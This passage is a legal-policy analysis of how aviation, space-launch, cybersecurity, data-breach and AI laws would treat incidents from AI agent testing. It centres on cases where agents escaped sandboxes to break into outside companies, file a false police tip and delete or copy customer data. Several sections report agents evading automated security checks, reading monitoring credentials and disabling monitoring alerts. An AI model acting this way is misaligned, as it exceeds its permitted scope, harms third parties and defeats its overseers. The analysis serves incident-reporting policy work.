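Who applies the test also matters. In Hong Kong, the investigation authority, AAIA, applies it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau considers the 20 examples an excellent list of what operators should report, and regulations due to take effect in 2023 required operators to report every event on the list. The bureau then decides which were serious incidents. This division of work would suit AI incidents too. Anthropic substantially revised its assessment of its own cases between July and September, which is a good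 reason not to make a duty to report depend on the originator's first impression.

### Test flights

US accident reporting has no general exemption for test or experimental flights. Part 830 applies to civil aircraft whatever the purpose of the flight, but does not cover aircraft operated by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. NTSB's *Commercial Space Investigations* records that the agency led the investigation when SpaceShipTwo, a commercial spacecraft, broke up during a test flight on October 31, 2014.

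Prototype drones are partly exempt. In the United States, substantial damage to a drone counts as an accident only if the drone has an airworthiness certificate. A note in Annex 13, quoted by SKYbrary, similarly limits investigations to unmanned aircraft with design or operational approval. So if a company crashes an uncertified drone into its own field and damages only the drone, the crash isn't an accident under Part 830. But the company must notify the NTSB if the drone seriously injures a passer-by or does more than $25,000 of damage to a neighbour's greenhouse.

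### Damage agreed in advance

In March, the FAA announced that it now licenses all commercial launches under a single rule, Part 450 (FAA, 2026). Operators must report and investigate any "mishap", which eCFR's *Organization and Definitions* defines in nine parts. The definition covers harm to people and outside property, the malfunction of a safety-critical system, a failure of the operator's safety procedures, and a launch that does not go to plan. A test launch can easily meet several of these criteria, and rocket companies sometimes expect to lose the vehicle they are testing. The FAA classified the first Starship launch, in April 2023, as a mishap on three grounds: a safety-critical malfunction, unplanned damage to launch property, and the unplanned loss of the vehicle.

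| Rule | Harm to people | Damage to outsiders' property | Other reportable or classified events |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 13 | Death or serious injury | Not part of the accident definition | Substantial damage to the aircraft; a missing aircraft; high probability of an accident |
| US Part 830 | Death or serious injury | More than $25,000 | Substantial damage to the aircraft; other listed serious incidents; an overdue aircraft |
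| US drone rule, section 107.9 | Serious injury or any loss of consciousness | More than $500 | None |
| US commercial space, section 401.7 | Death, serious injury, or a high risk of either | Substantial, as determined by the FAA | Safety failures; hazardous debris outside the planned area; unplanned damage or loss; an incomplete launch |

Section 450.175, on the eCFR site, has an optional exception for "test-induced damage". Such damage does not count as a mishap if it meets three conditions. The operator must have discussed the possible damage with the FAA early enough for the agency to evaluate it. The damage must fall within the scope of that discussion. And it must not have caused a death or serious injury, damaged property unconnected with the licensed activity, or sent hazardous debris outside the hazard area. To apply for the exception, the operator submits the test's objectives,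 limits, expected outcomes, risks, procedures and duration.

Any damage to an outsider's property disqualifies the operator from the exception, but the damage is itself a mishap only if the FAA considers it substantial. A broken fence might therefore not be a mishap, but it would probably make the loss of the rocket reportable again.

Starship's ninth flight shows how narrowly the exception applies. Both stages were destroyed on May 27, 2025. *FAA requires SpaceX to investigate Starship Flight 9 mishap* quotes an FAA statement that one of SpaceX's approved exceptions covered the loss of the booster but none covered the loss of the upper stage, so SpaceX had to investigate the latter as a mishap. Inside Outer Space quotes the FAA as saying all the debris landed within the hazard areas and the agency had evaluated each exception before approving the launch.

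Two earlier launches in 2025 had dropped debris outside the areas closed to aircraft (Via Satellite, 2025). After the second, the FAA delayed 171 departures by an average of 28 minutes, diverted 28 flights and put 40 in holding patterns, according to FLYING's *FAA Approves SpaceX Starship Return to Flight With New Safety Considerations*. Nobody reported an injury, and damage on the ground was minimal. Both launches were reportable because the rocket failed, and the definition of a mishap does not include passengers' lost time.

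### How far the exception fits AI tests

An exception of this kind would spare AI developers from filing many pointless reports. For example, a cybersecurity evaluation may be meant to end with a broken practice server, which nobody outside the company needs to hear about. The developer would describe the test and its limits beforehand. It would not have to report damage inside the practice environment, but it would have to report any damage to an outsider and any action that crossed the agreed network boundary.

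The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly fall outside such an exception, and the compromise of Artifactory that responders found on July 5 probably would too. Artifactory was OpenAI's own system, so a rule limited to outside harm would not cover its compromise. But the space rules also cover safety-critical malfunctions and unplanned damage to the operator's own property. An equally broad AI rule could have required a report up to six days before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production systems.

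The scope condition would also help with the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where staff deliberately left internet access on. Permission for an agent to use the internet would not cover deceiving people online unless the test plan had included that.

The false police tip fits much less well. Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions did not prohibit submitting forms, and the model did not cross a network boundary or damage property. A rule that covered this case would have to limit what an agent may do on a site as well as which sites it may reach. The 20 visa applications raise the same difficulty, because the State Department's form was open to the public.

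Property damage is an awkward measure for other AI cases too. Copying a company's source code leaves the original intact, so there may be nothing to repair and no total loss whose value could be estimated. The FAA's separate launch liability rules, in the eCFR, define property damage as the destruction, impairment or loss of "tangible property". An agent could copy an entire customer database without causing property damage under that definition, so lowering the reporting threshold from $25,000 to $500 would not make the copying reportable.

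Harm from an AI test run can also continue after the run ends. Once an aircraft comes to rest, the flight is over and its debris stays where it fell. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, however, kept reaching new systems after the model uploaded it, and stolen credentials remain usable until someone replaces them. An AI rule that covered only what happened during a test run could miss most of the harm the run caused.

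The number of tests also matters. The FAA can evaluate each exception because a launch is a large, separately planned event. An AI training run contains thousands of practice tasks, so a regulator could realistically approve categories of test and a common set of limits, but not each task.

AI incidents differ most from aviation and launch accidents in how people find out about them. A crash leaves wreckage, and launch operators must track a rocket's position and velocity in real time, so they can usually tell whether it left the hazard area. An AI agent's break-in may leave no visible damage, and the only record may be a few lines in a long transcript that nobody has read. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents involving agents as sequences of reasoning steps, tool use and memory access. The paper mainly covers attacks on agents, but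 suggests that its way of describing an agent could also be used when the agent caused the incident. It warns that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that built up gradually. Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed for at least that long, so a developer that kept its logs for only six months might have had no logs of it left to search in August.

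## What cybersecurity and data breach laws count as a reportable event

Most cybersecurity and data breach laws require an organisation to report only compromises of its own systems or data, so they fit Hugging Face's position in July 2026 much better than OpenAI's. By contrast, an aircraft operator must report serious damage to a neighbour's hangar even if its own aircraft is unharmed. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reported in September that a US company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless the behaviour involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers, or meets an industry-specific trigger.

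### The US critical infrastructure law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organisations in sectors such as energy, healthcare and information technology to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Section 681 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code describes the reportable event as "a substantial cyber incident experienced by a covered entity". A covered entity is an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that meets the criteria in CISA's final rule.

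CIRCIA leaves out near misses. Its definition of a cyber incident excludes an occurrence that "imminently, but not actually, jeopardizes" a system or the information on it. If an AI agent tried a stolen password on a power company's server and the server rejected it, probably nobody would have to report the attempt.

CISA decides which incidents are substantial, but section 681b of the U.S. Code sets a minimum. The incident must involve at least one of these:

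- A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or network, or a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations.
- Disruption of business or industrial operations, for example through ransomware or a zero-day, which is a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about.
- Unauthorised access or disruption that comes through a compromised cloud provider, data host or other supplier.

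CISA must also consider the novelty of the attack and the number of people it affected, directly or indirectly. Harm to outsiders can therefore make an incident substantial, but it does not require the originator to report it. If a developer's agent breaks into a power company, any duty to report falls on the power company. CISA could hardly change this in its rule, because the statute places the duty on "a covered entity that experiences" the incident. The developer may report voluntarily under section 681c.

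CIRCIA's reporting duty is not yet in force. CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The statute required a final rule within 18 months, by October 2025. In June 2026 CISA was still gathering views at town halls, which *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats as a guide to possible changes. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and it was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A major federal rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, so the duty will not apply before 2027.

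National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a proposed reporting duty that would generally cover any company in one of 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and some smaller ones. These criteria could still change. Information technology is one of the sectors, and OpenAI would almost certainly be large enough to be covered, while Hugging Face's position is less certain.

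### Tests that the system's owner requested

Companies often hire specialists to break into their systems and look for weaknesses. CIRCIA does not require companies to report these tests, because it excludes an incident that someone carries out in good faith and "in response to a specific request by the owner or operator" of the system.

A cybersecurity evaluation inside a sandbox easily meets these conditions, because the owner of the practice servers has asked for the attack. Once the agent reaches a third party's system, the request no longer covers its actions. OpenAI had set its agents ExploitGym tasks, but Hugging Face had not asked anyone to attack its servers, so the exclusion would not have applied even if OpenAI meant no harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying that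 he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

The same reasoning applies to the Claude Opus 4.7 exercise, in which the fictional target company had the same name as a real company's domain. Anthropic and its testing partner had authorised an attack on the fictional company, but they had no power to authorise one on the real company.

However, a tester whose attack falls outside the exclusion still has no duty to report it to CISA. The exclusion relieves a covered entity of reporting an attack it requested. When a test strays into another organisation's system, that organisation has to report it. A rule for AI testing could keep the request condition but place the duty on the developer, who would have to report whenever its agent compromises a system whose owner did not ask for the test.

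### Breaches of personal data

Article 4(12) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach broadly, as a breach of security that leads to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" personal data. The definition does not require an attacker or malice. Claude Opus 4.7's bulk download of user data and its deletion of records would both have qualified if the records concerned identifiable people and EU law applied.

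The limit arises because Article 33 places the reporting duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. As adopted in 2016, the article exempts breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A company is normally the controller of its customer records. If a developer's agent copies those records, the developer then holds personal data, but it is unclear whether it becomes a controller of a copy that none of its staff meant to take. Even if it does, the security that failed was the other company's. The developer would have a clearer duty to report if the copied records later leaked from its own machines.

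US breach laws are narrower. All 50 states have one, but CNA notes that their requirements differ and that there is no comprehensive federal law. California's, for example, covers the "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that compromises personal information the business maintains. The law lists what counts as personal information, such as a name combined with a Social Security number, or a username combined with a password. An agent that deleted customer records without copying them would not cause a breach under this wording. Some states, including New York and Florida, also cover unauthorised access.

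California has its own exception for good-faith acquisition of data by an employee or agent of the business for the business's purposes. "Agent" has its ordinary legal meaning of someone who acts on the business's behalf, so the exception does not apply when a developer's AI agent takes another company's data.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, comes closest to covering an originator whose own systems were not harmed. It applies through national laws to "essential" and "important" entities in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Article 23 requires them to report significant incidents. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for the entity itself, or "considerable material or non-material damage" to other people or organisations.

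NIS2 defines an "incident" as an event that compromises data or services on network and information systems, without specifying whose systems. This definition seems to cover what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But Article 23 opens by requiring entities to report incidents that significantly affect the provision of "their services", meaning the reporting entity's own services. The obvious case is a hospital whose systems fail, harming its patients. OpenAI's agents damaged Hugging Face's security without interrupting any OpenAI service, so a regulator would probably find it hard to apply the article to OpenAI.

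NIS2 does not list AI development as a sector, though it could cover a developer as a cloud computing provider. A 2024 EU regulation sets more specific thresholds for cloud providers and several other digital services. An incident meets them if the reporting entity itself suffers the theft of trade secrets or a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Incidents that cause death or considerable damage to health also count, whoever is harmed. A cloud provider whose agent copied another organisation's source code would therefore probably not meet any of these thresholds.

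The Cyber Resilience Act covers products instead of organisations. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. Severe incidents include events that could introduce malicious code into a product or its users' systems. A developer has to report these problems in its own product, but if its agent exploits a flaw in someone else's product, any duty to report falls on that product's manufacturer.

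The flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in JFrog's Artifactory is hard to classify under the Act. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission, and its preamble exempts flaws found through good-faith testing. An AI agent that attacks a system during a badly contained test does not clearly fit either description. The developer meant no harm, but it was not testing the product for the benefit of its users either. The Act was not yet in force for JFrog in July. If the same thing happened now, JFrog would have to decide whether another company's software agent was a malicious actor.

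### Material incidents at public companies

US public companies use Form 8-K to announce major events between their regular financial reports. SEC (2023), a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, added Item 1.05 to the form. This item requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident that it experiences and determines to be material. According to CNA, the deadline is four business days after that determination.

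Two parts of the SEC's definition matter for AI testing. JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity* quotes it as covering unauthorised occurrences "on or conducted through the registrant's information systems", where the registrant is the company that files. The occurrences must also jeopardise the registrant's own systems or the information in them. An attack that an agent launches from its developer's servers is conducted through the developer's systems, but it does not meet the second requirement if it harms only an outside organisation's server.

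The company's information systems include those it uses as well as those it owns, so a developer could have an incident of its own if its agent broke into one of its suppliers. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so the intrusion might have met the definition if OpenAI had been a public company, but only because of the risk to OpenAI's information.

An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must weigh qualitative as well as quantitative factors, according to National Law Review. On quantitative factors, a large company is less likely to have to disclose a given loss. NDTV's *Anthropic Unveils Blockbuster IPO Plan As First-Half Losses Hit $80 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 at about $16.3 billion, so a $16 million loss would be about 0.1% of it. The same loss could close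 a small company whose database an agent had wiped. On qualitative factors, an intrusion that costs little could still make customers doubt that the developer controls its models.

Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* notes that a series of related occurrences can require a report even if each one is immaterial alone. Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases might count as related, because they involved the same testing partner and internet access that should have been off. To be reportable, they would still have to jeopardise Anthropic's own systems or information.

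### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic must now file a Form 8-K for any incident that meets Item 1.05. It published its Form S-1, the registration document for a share offering, on October 26, 2026. CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) reports that the SEC declared the registration effective on November 18. Trading began the next day, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June but does not plan to list until 2027, so Item 1.05 does not yet apply to it.

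An S-1 can reveal incidents that Item 1.05 would not cover, because a company must tell investors about the main risks to its business. US courts have also found that a company may mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when the event has already happened. A developer whose agents have broken into outside systems therefore has a good reason to disclose the break-ins in its S-1.

*Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that Anthropic's S-1 described four models reaching outside systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early model working on an impossible task found a stored password, gained administrator access to a third party's system, took more credentials, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal data. This was probably the January case involving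 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had already published three of the incidents in July and the fourth in September, although the article describes them as previously undisclosed. Some details, such as the length of the sessions, may have been new.

The filing treats these events as risks to Anthropic. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* quotes Anthropic's warning that the actions of AI agents could harm its "reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations". The filing did not name the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic said the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic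 investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage its business. By that reasoning, an incident at OpenAI could matter to Anthropic's shareholders, although Item 1.05 would not require Anthropic to report it.

The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An affected organisation could find its own case described there, but it would have to recognise the case without seeing its own name.

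### The Hugging Face case under each law

The table applies each law to the July intrusion as if it had been in force and covered both companies. The reporting duties under CIRCIA and the Cyber Resilience Act were not yet in force when the intrusion happened, and neither company had listed shares.

| Law | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Reportable: a substantial loss of confidentiality | Not for the intrusion; possibly for the compromise of Artifactory |
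| GDPR | Reportable if the agents reached personal data and people were at risk | Probably not reportable |
| California breach law | Reportable if the agents took unencrypted personal information of a listed kind | Probably not reportable |
| NIS2 | Probably reportable | Arguable, because of the damage to others, but doubtful |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Possibly reportable, because an agent proposed a change to the source code | Probably not reportable |
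| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Reportable if material | Reportable only if it put OpenAI's own systems or information at risk and was material |

The breach at Hugging Face would fairly clearly be reportable under CIRCIA, because the agents took credentials and private source code. The law also requires a report to identify whoever the company reasonably believes was responsible, where it can. Hugging Face could not have done so when it announced the breach on July 16. After OpenAI contacted it on July 20, Hugging Face would have had to tell CISA about OpenAI's role, because the statute requires an update when substantial new information becomes available.

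The personal data laws are harder to apply because they depend on what the agents took. The Record reports that Hugging Face initially found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and was still checking whether partner or customer data had been affected. Service credentials belong to the company and would not normally count as personal information. OpenAI later reported that an agent had also downloaded a user's private file. If the file contained personal data, the download could have created a duty to notify under the GDPR and perhaps under state law. An affected organisation may therefore need the originator's logs to work out whether it has to notify anyone.

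OpenAI's most plausible duty to report concerns the compromise of Artifactory on its own network, which responders discovered on July 5. CIRCIA can require a company to report a substantial loss of integrity in its own system. The exclusion for requested tests would not clearly help OpenAI, because it had asked its agents to attack practice servers, not Artifactory. The definition of an incident also requires action "without lawful authority", and OpenAI could argue that its own software, running on its own machines, had that authority. No court appears to have settled how those words apply to an AI agent.

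If that argument failed, the 72-hour deadline would have expired on about July 8, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. But the report would have described a compromised software store at OpenAI and might not have pointed to Hugging Face, even though agents had already misused Hugging Face tokens in May.

The two companies also gave accounts of how the agents got in that The Record describes as materially different. Hugging Face traced the initial access to a malicious dataset that ran code in its processing pipeline, while OpenAI's first account mentioned stolen credentials and a zero-day. Both may be partly right, since the agents made many attempts. A report from Hugging Face alone would have covered what happened on its own servers but could not have shown how the agents got out of OpenAI's network.

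## What AI laws and federal guidance count as a reportable event

AI laws require developers to report, which cybersecurity laws mostly do not. A developer could therefore have to report an intrusion at another company even if its own systems were unharmed. But the definitions in the AI laws mostly cover disasters, and the European Union's law also exempts much of what developers do before a model goes on sale. Most of the 2026 cases either don't meet the legal definitions or only arguably meet them. The federal guidance of October 2026 describes the cases much better, but it is voluntary.

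### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The company must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, summarise the four kinds of event that count:

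- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the internal numbers that make up the trained model, leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit deception does not count.

The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime without meaningful human intervention, or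 evade the control of its developer or user.

The Hugging Face intrusion involved two of those three kinds of conduct, since the agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control while doing it, but it was too small in scale to qualify. Even if an agent broke into 50 small companies and cost each of them $10 million, the total of $500 million would fall below the damage threshold.

Gluck's summary counts intangible property, so stolen source code could in principle count toward the total, unlike under the FAA's launch liability rules. The summary also lists "loss of property" alongside death and injury in the part on loss of control. Kodama and Chen's later guide mentions only death and injury there, which is probably the correct reading. The difference matters for test incidents, because if any loss of property were enough, Anthropic might have had to report Claude Opus 4.7's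 deletion of the customer records.

SB 53 has no general exemption for unreleased models. It applies from the start of training, and Gluck notes that a report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The law would therefore cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion if OpenAI used enough computing power to train it. Incidents during testing fall outside the law mainly because they rarely hurt anyone.

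The duty also covers some tests that other organisations run. A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" (statutory wording quoted by Kodama and Chen). If Claude Mythos 5 had injured someone during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Anthropic would probably have had to report the injury to California once it found out. The institute would have had no such duty, because SB 53 and New York's law place obligations only on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

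### Deception outside a test for deception

Only the fourth category of incident in SB 53, which covers deception, can apply when nobody has suffered harm. The deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Excluding some evaluations makes sense because developers deliberately set up situations in which a model has a reason to deceive them. Without the exclusion, they would have to consider filing a legal report whenever the model did so. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym tested whether agents could exploit security flaws, so if an agent misled OpenAI's monitoring systems during that test, OpenAI could not easily claim that the test was designed to elicit this.

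Some evidence suggests that agents did this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. The agents also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

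It is arguable whether evading an automated check amounts to deceiving the developer. Disguising a command so that a filter will pass it is easier to call deception than using an unmonitored route. The level of risk is also arguable. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, which suggests they could have done far more damage, but OpenAI could reply that the actual damage was far from catastrophic. The developer makes this judgement first because only it has the logs.

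A later case may fit better. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The evaluation exclusion would not apply to agents doing ordinary internal work, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

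California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither that article nor the Associated Press report mentions a failure to report under SB 53. The omission is weak evidence about the reach of the fourth limb, because a prosecutor may have other reasons to prefer older, broader laws.

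The state may still learn indirectly about an event that is not a critical safety incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer that took the Artifactory compromise seriously would presumably mention it in its next assessment, but the summary need not list the incidents behind the assessment.

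### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered test incidents much better than the final one probably does. That earlier version, which Gluck compares with SB 53, would have required developers to report any "safety incident". This meant either an incident of critical harm (at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage) or one of several lesser events if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

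The lesser events included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the escape of a model's weights. The Hugging Face intrusion would have met the first two descriptions, because agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack and OpenAI's controls failed critically. OpenAI could still have disputed that the intrusion was evidence of increased risk, but it would have had to argue about what the intrusion revealed, because the modest damage would not have settled the question.

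Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and its final text is closer to California's SB 53 than earlier versions were. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws "quite similar", except that New York's has a shorter reporting window and more detailed requirements for safety frameworks. An event that a developer does not have to report in California is therefore probably not reportable in New York either.

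Illinois had approved a similar law, SB 315, by June 2026. CSIS finds that every current state bill it compares, including SB 315, defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the known test incidents comes near those figures. If a state requires a report only after harm on that scale has occurred, a developer could have many break-ins and never have to report one.

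### Serious incidents in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has lower thresholds. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
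- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, and property damage has no minimum value. Under the third result, an AI agent that copied a customer database might cause a serious incident without injuring anyone or breaking anything, because the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. This reading is plausible, although a regulator might hesitate to treat every leaked record as serious.

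Two articles use the definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. An agent undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation would not normally be a high-risk system. Article 55, which is more relevant, covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. This category generally starts at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must report relevant information about serious incidents to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

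The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how a provider can comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. The Code's list of reportable events includes one that Article 3(49) does not name, which Kodama and Chen summarise as a "serious cybersecurity breach, including model weight exfiltration". Weight theft is only an example, so the natural reading also covers an agent that breaks into another company's production servers.

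OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under that wording. The Code had applied to its signatories since August 2025, although the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, a few weeks after the intrusion. But the Code explains how to comply with Article 55, so it cannot easily extend that article to models the Act leaves out.

### The EU exemption for research and testing

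Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. Similarly, the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

The Next Web argues that Article 55 may not have applied to the model that did most of the work at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes it as an internal research model, and it was never on the market. If providers have duties only for models on the market, OpenAI had none for this one, however much damage it did.

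That argument is weaker because the ExploitGym runs also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If Sol was on the EU market in July and its agents contributed to the intrusion, OpenAI could have had a duty to report Sol's part. Article 3(49) covers incidents that a system causes "directly or indirectly", so Sol need not have been the main cause. Even if OpenAI was still testing Sol, the exemption in Article 2(8) would not apply, because it covers only testing before a model goes on the market.

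The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 3(57) defines this as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A test does not meet this definition merely because it reaches a real server. Someone has to plan such a test, so an accidental escape from a sandbox does not fit the definition well, though a test that deliberately puts an agent on live websites comes closer.

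Recital 97, in the preamble, can be read either way. It links providers' obligations to placing a model on the market. It also says those obligations should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, provided that "the rights of natural persons are not affected". An agent that downloads a stranger's private file may well affect that person's rights. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles, and this one would have to override a fairly clear definition to cover a model that never went on sale.

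The European Commission's guidelines for providers hint at a wider view. In a passage quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission warns that providers outside the Code may face more requests for access to evaluate their models "throughout the entire model lifecycle". A lifecycle would ordinarily include development. However, the passage concerns supervision and does not settle whether a provider must report an incident involving a model it never releases.

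Article 55 probably covers a model already on sale, even during a test, but not a purely internal one. It is less clear whether it covers early versions of models that later go on sale. In August, for example, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The reporting duty could arguably depend on the model's status when the event happened or when the provider found out. The first reading is simpler, but it would let a developer keep quiet about a pre-release intrusion by a model that its customers now use.

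### Control incidents and near misses

US federal guidance avoids most of these problems because it defines a control incident by the agent's significant, uninstructed actions and not by the harm they do. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), such an incident can happen during "development, evaluation, or use", so tests are covered. The limits that the agent compromises must define its task or keep it under human oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence.)

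The limits may be "explicit or implicit". Including implicit limits is useful because nobody can list everything an agent should not do, but people can disagree about what those limits are. If a developer never thought about police tip forms, and so never explicitly forbade them, it is debatable whether it had implicitly forbidden them.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies give prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or file hoping an agent will obey it, as an example of direction by an adversary. If an agent follows instructions hidden on a page and sends its operator's files to a stranger, the action counts as instructed. The same applies to an intentionally backdoored model, which someone has altered to misbehave on a signal. The agencies would not treat prompt injection or a backdoor as the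 primary cause of a control incident.

This distinction helps engineers, because an agent that obeys a stranger needs better protection from hostile text, while one that leaves its sandbox unprompted has a different fault. The distinction matters much less to an organisation whose database the agent has emptied. The developer may also need a long investigation to tell which kind of event it was, so waiting for the answer before reporting would be unwise. The words "primary cause" help a little, because an injected instruction might start an episode in which the agent goes well beyond what the attacker asked for.

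The Claude Opus 4.7 attack is harder to classify as "uninstructed", because the real company shared its name with the fictional target and Anthropic could argue that the model did roughly what it was told. But the guidance measures actions against the *intended* scope of the task, and its examples of control incidents include exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". Internet access that testers left on by mistake fits that description well.

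The guidance's near-miss category could cover many events. For example, if testers discovered that a practice machine had been online for a week but its agents happened not to use the connection, that could count as a near miss because a control incident was easy to foresee. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations may have produced many near misses in addition to the intrusions, and CIRCIA would exclude all of these near misses.

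The word "significant" is the weakest part of the definition. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to set their own severity scores and leave a common scoring system to future work, so two developers could classify the same event differently. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for training and testing, but the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. According to National Law Review's summary, organisations should notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target. They should meet their legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to specialised centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. The last practice covers public disclosure.

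The notice to intermediate parties would help people like the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents used on their way to Hugging Face. The notice is voluntary, but National Law Review expects courts and contracting parties to use the guidance as a benchmark for reasonable behaviour.

### The White House demand of October 9

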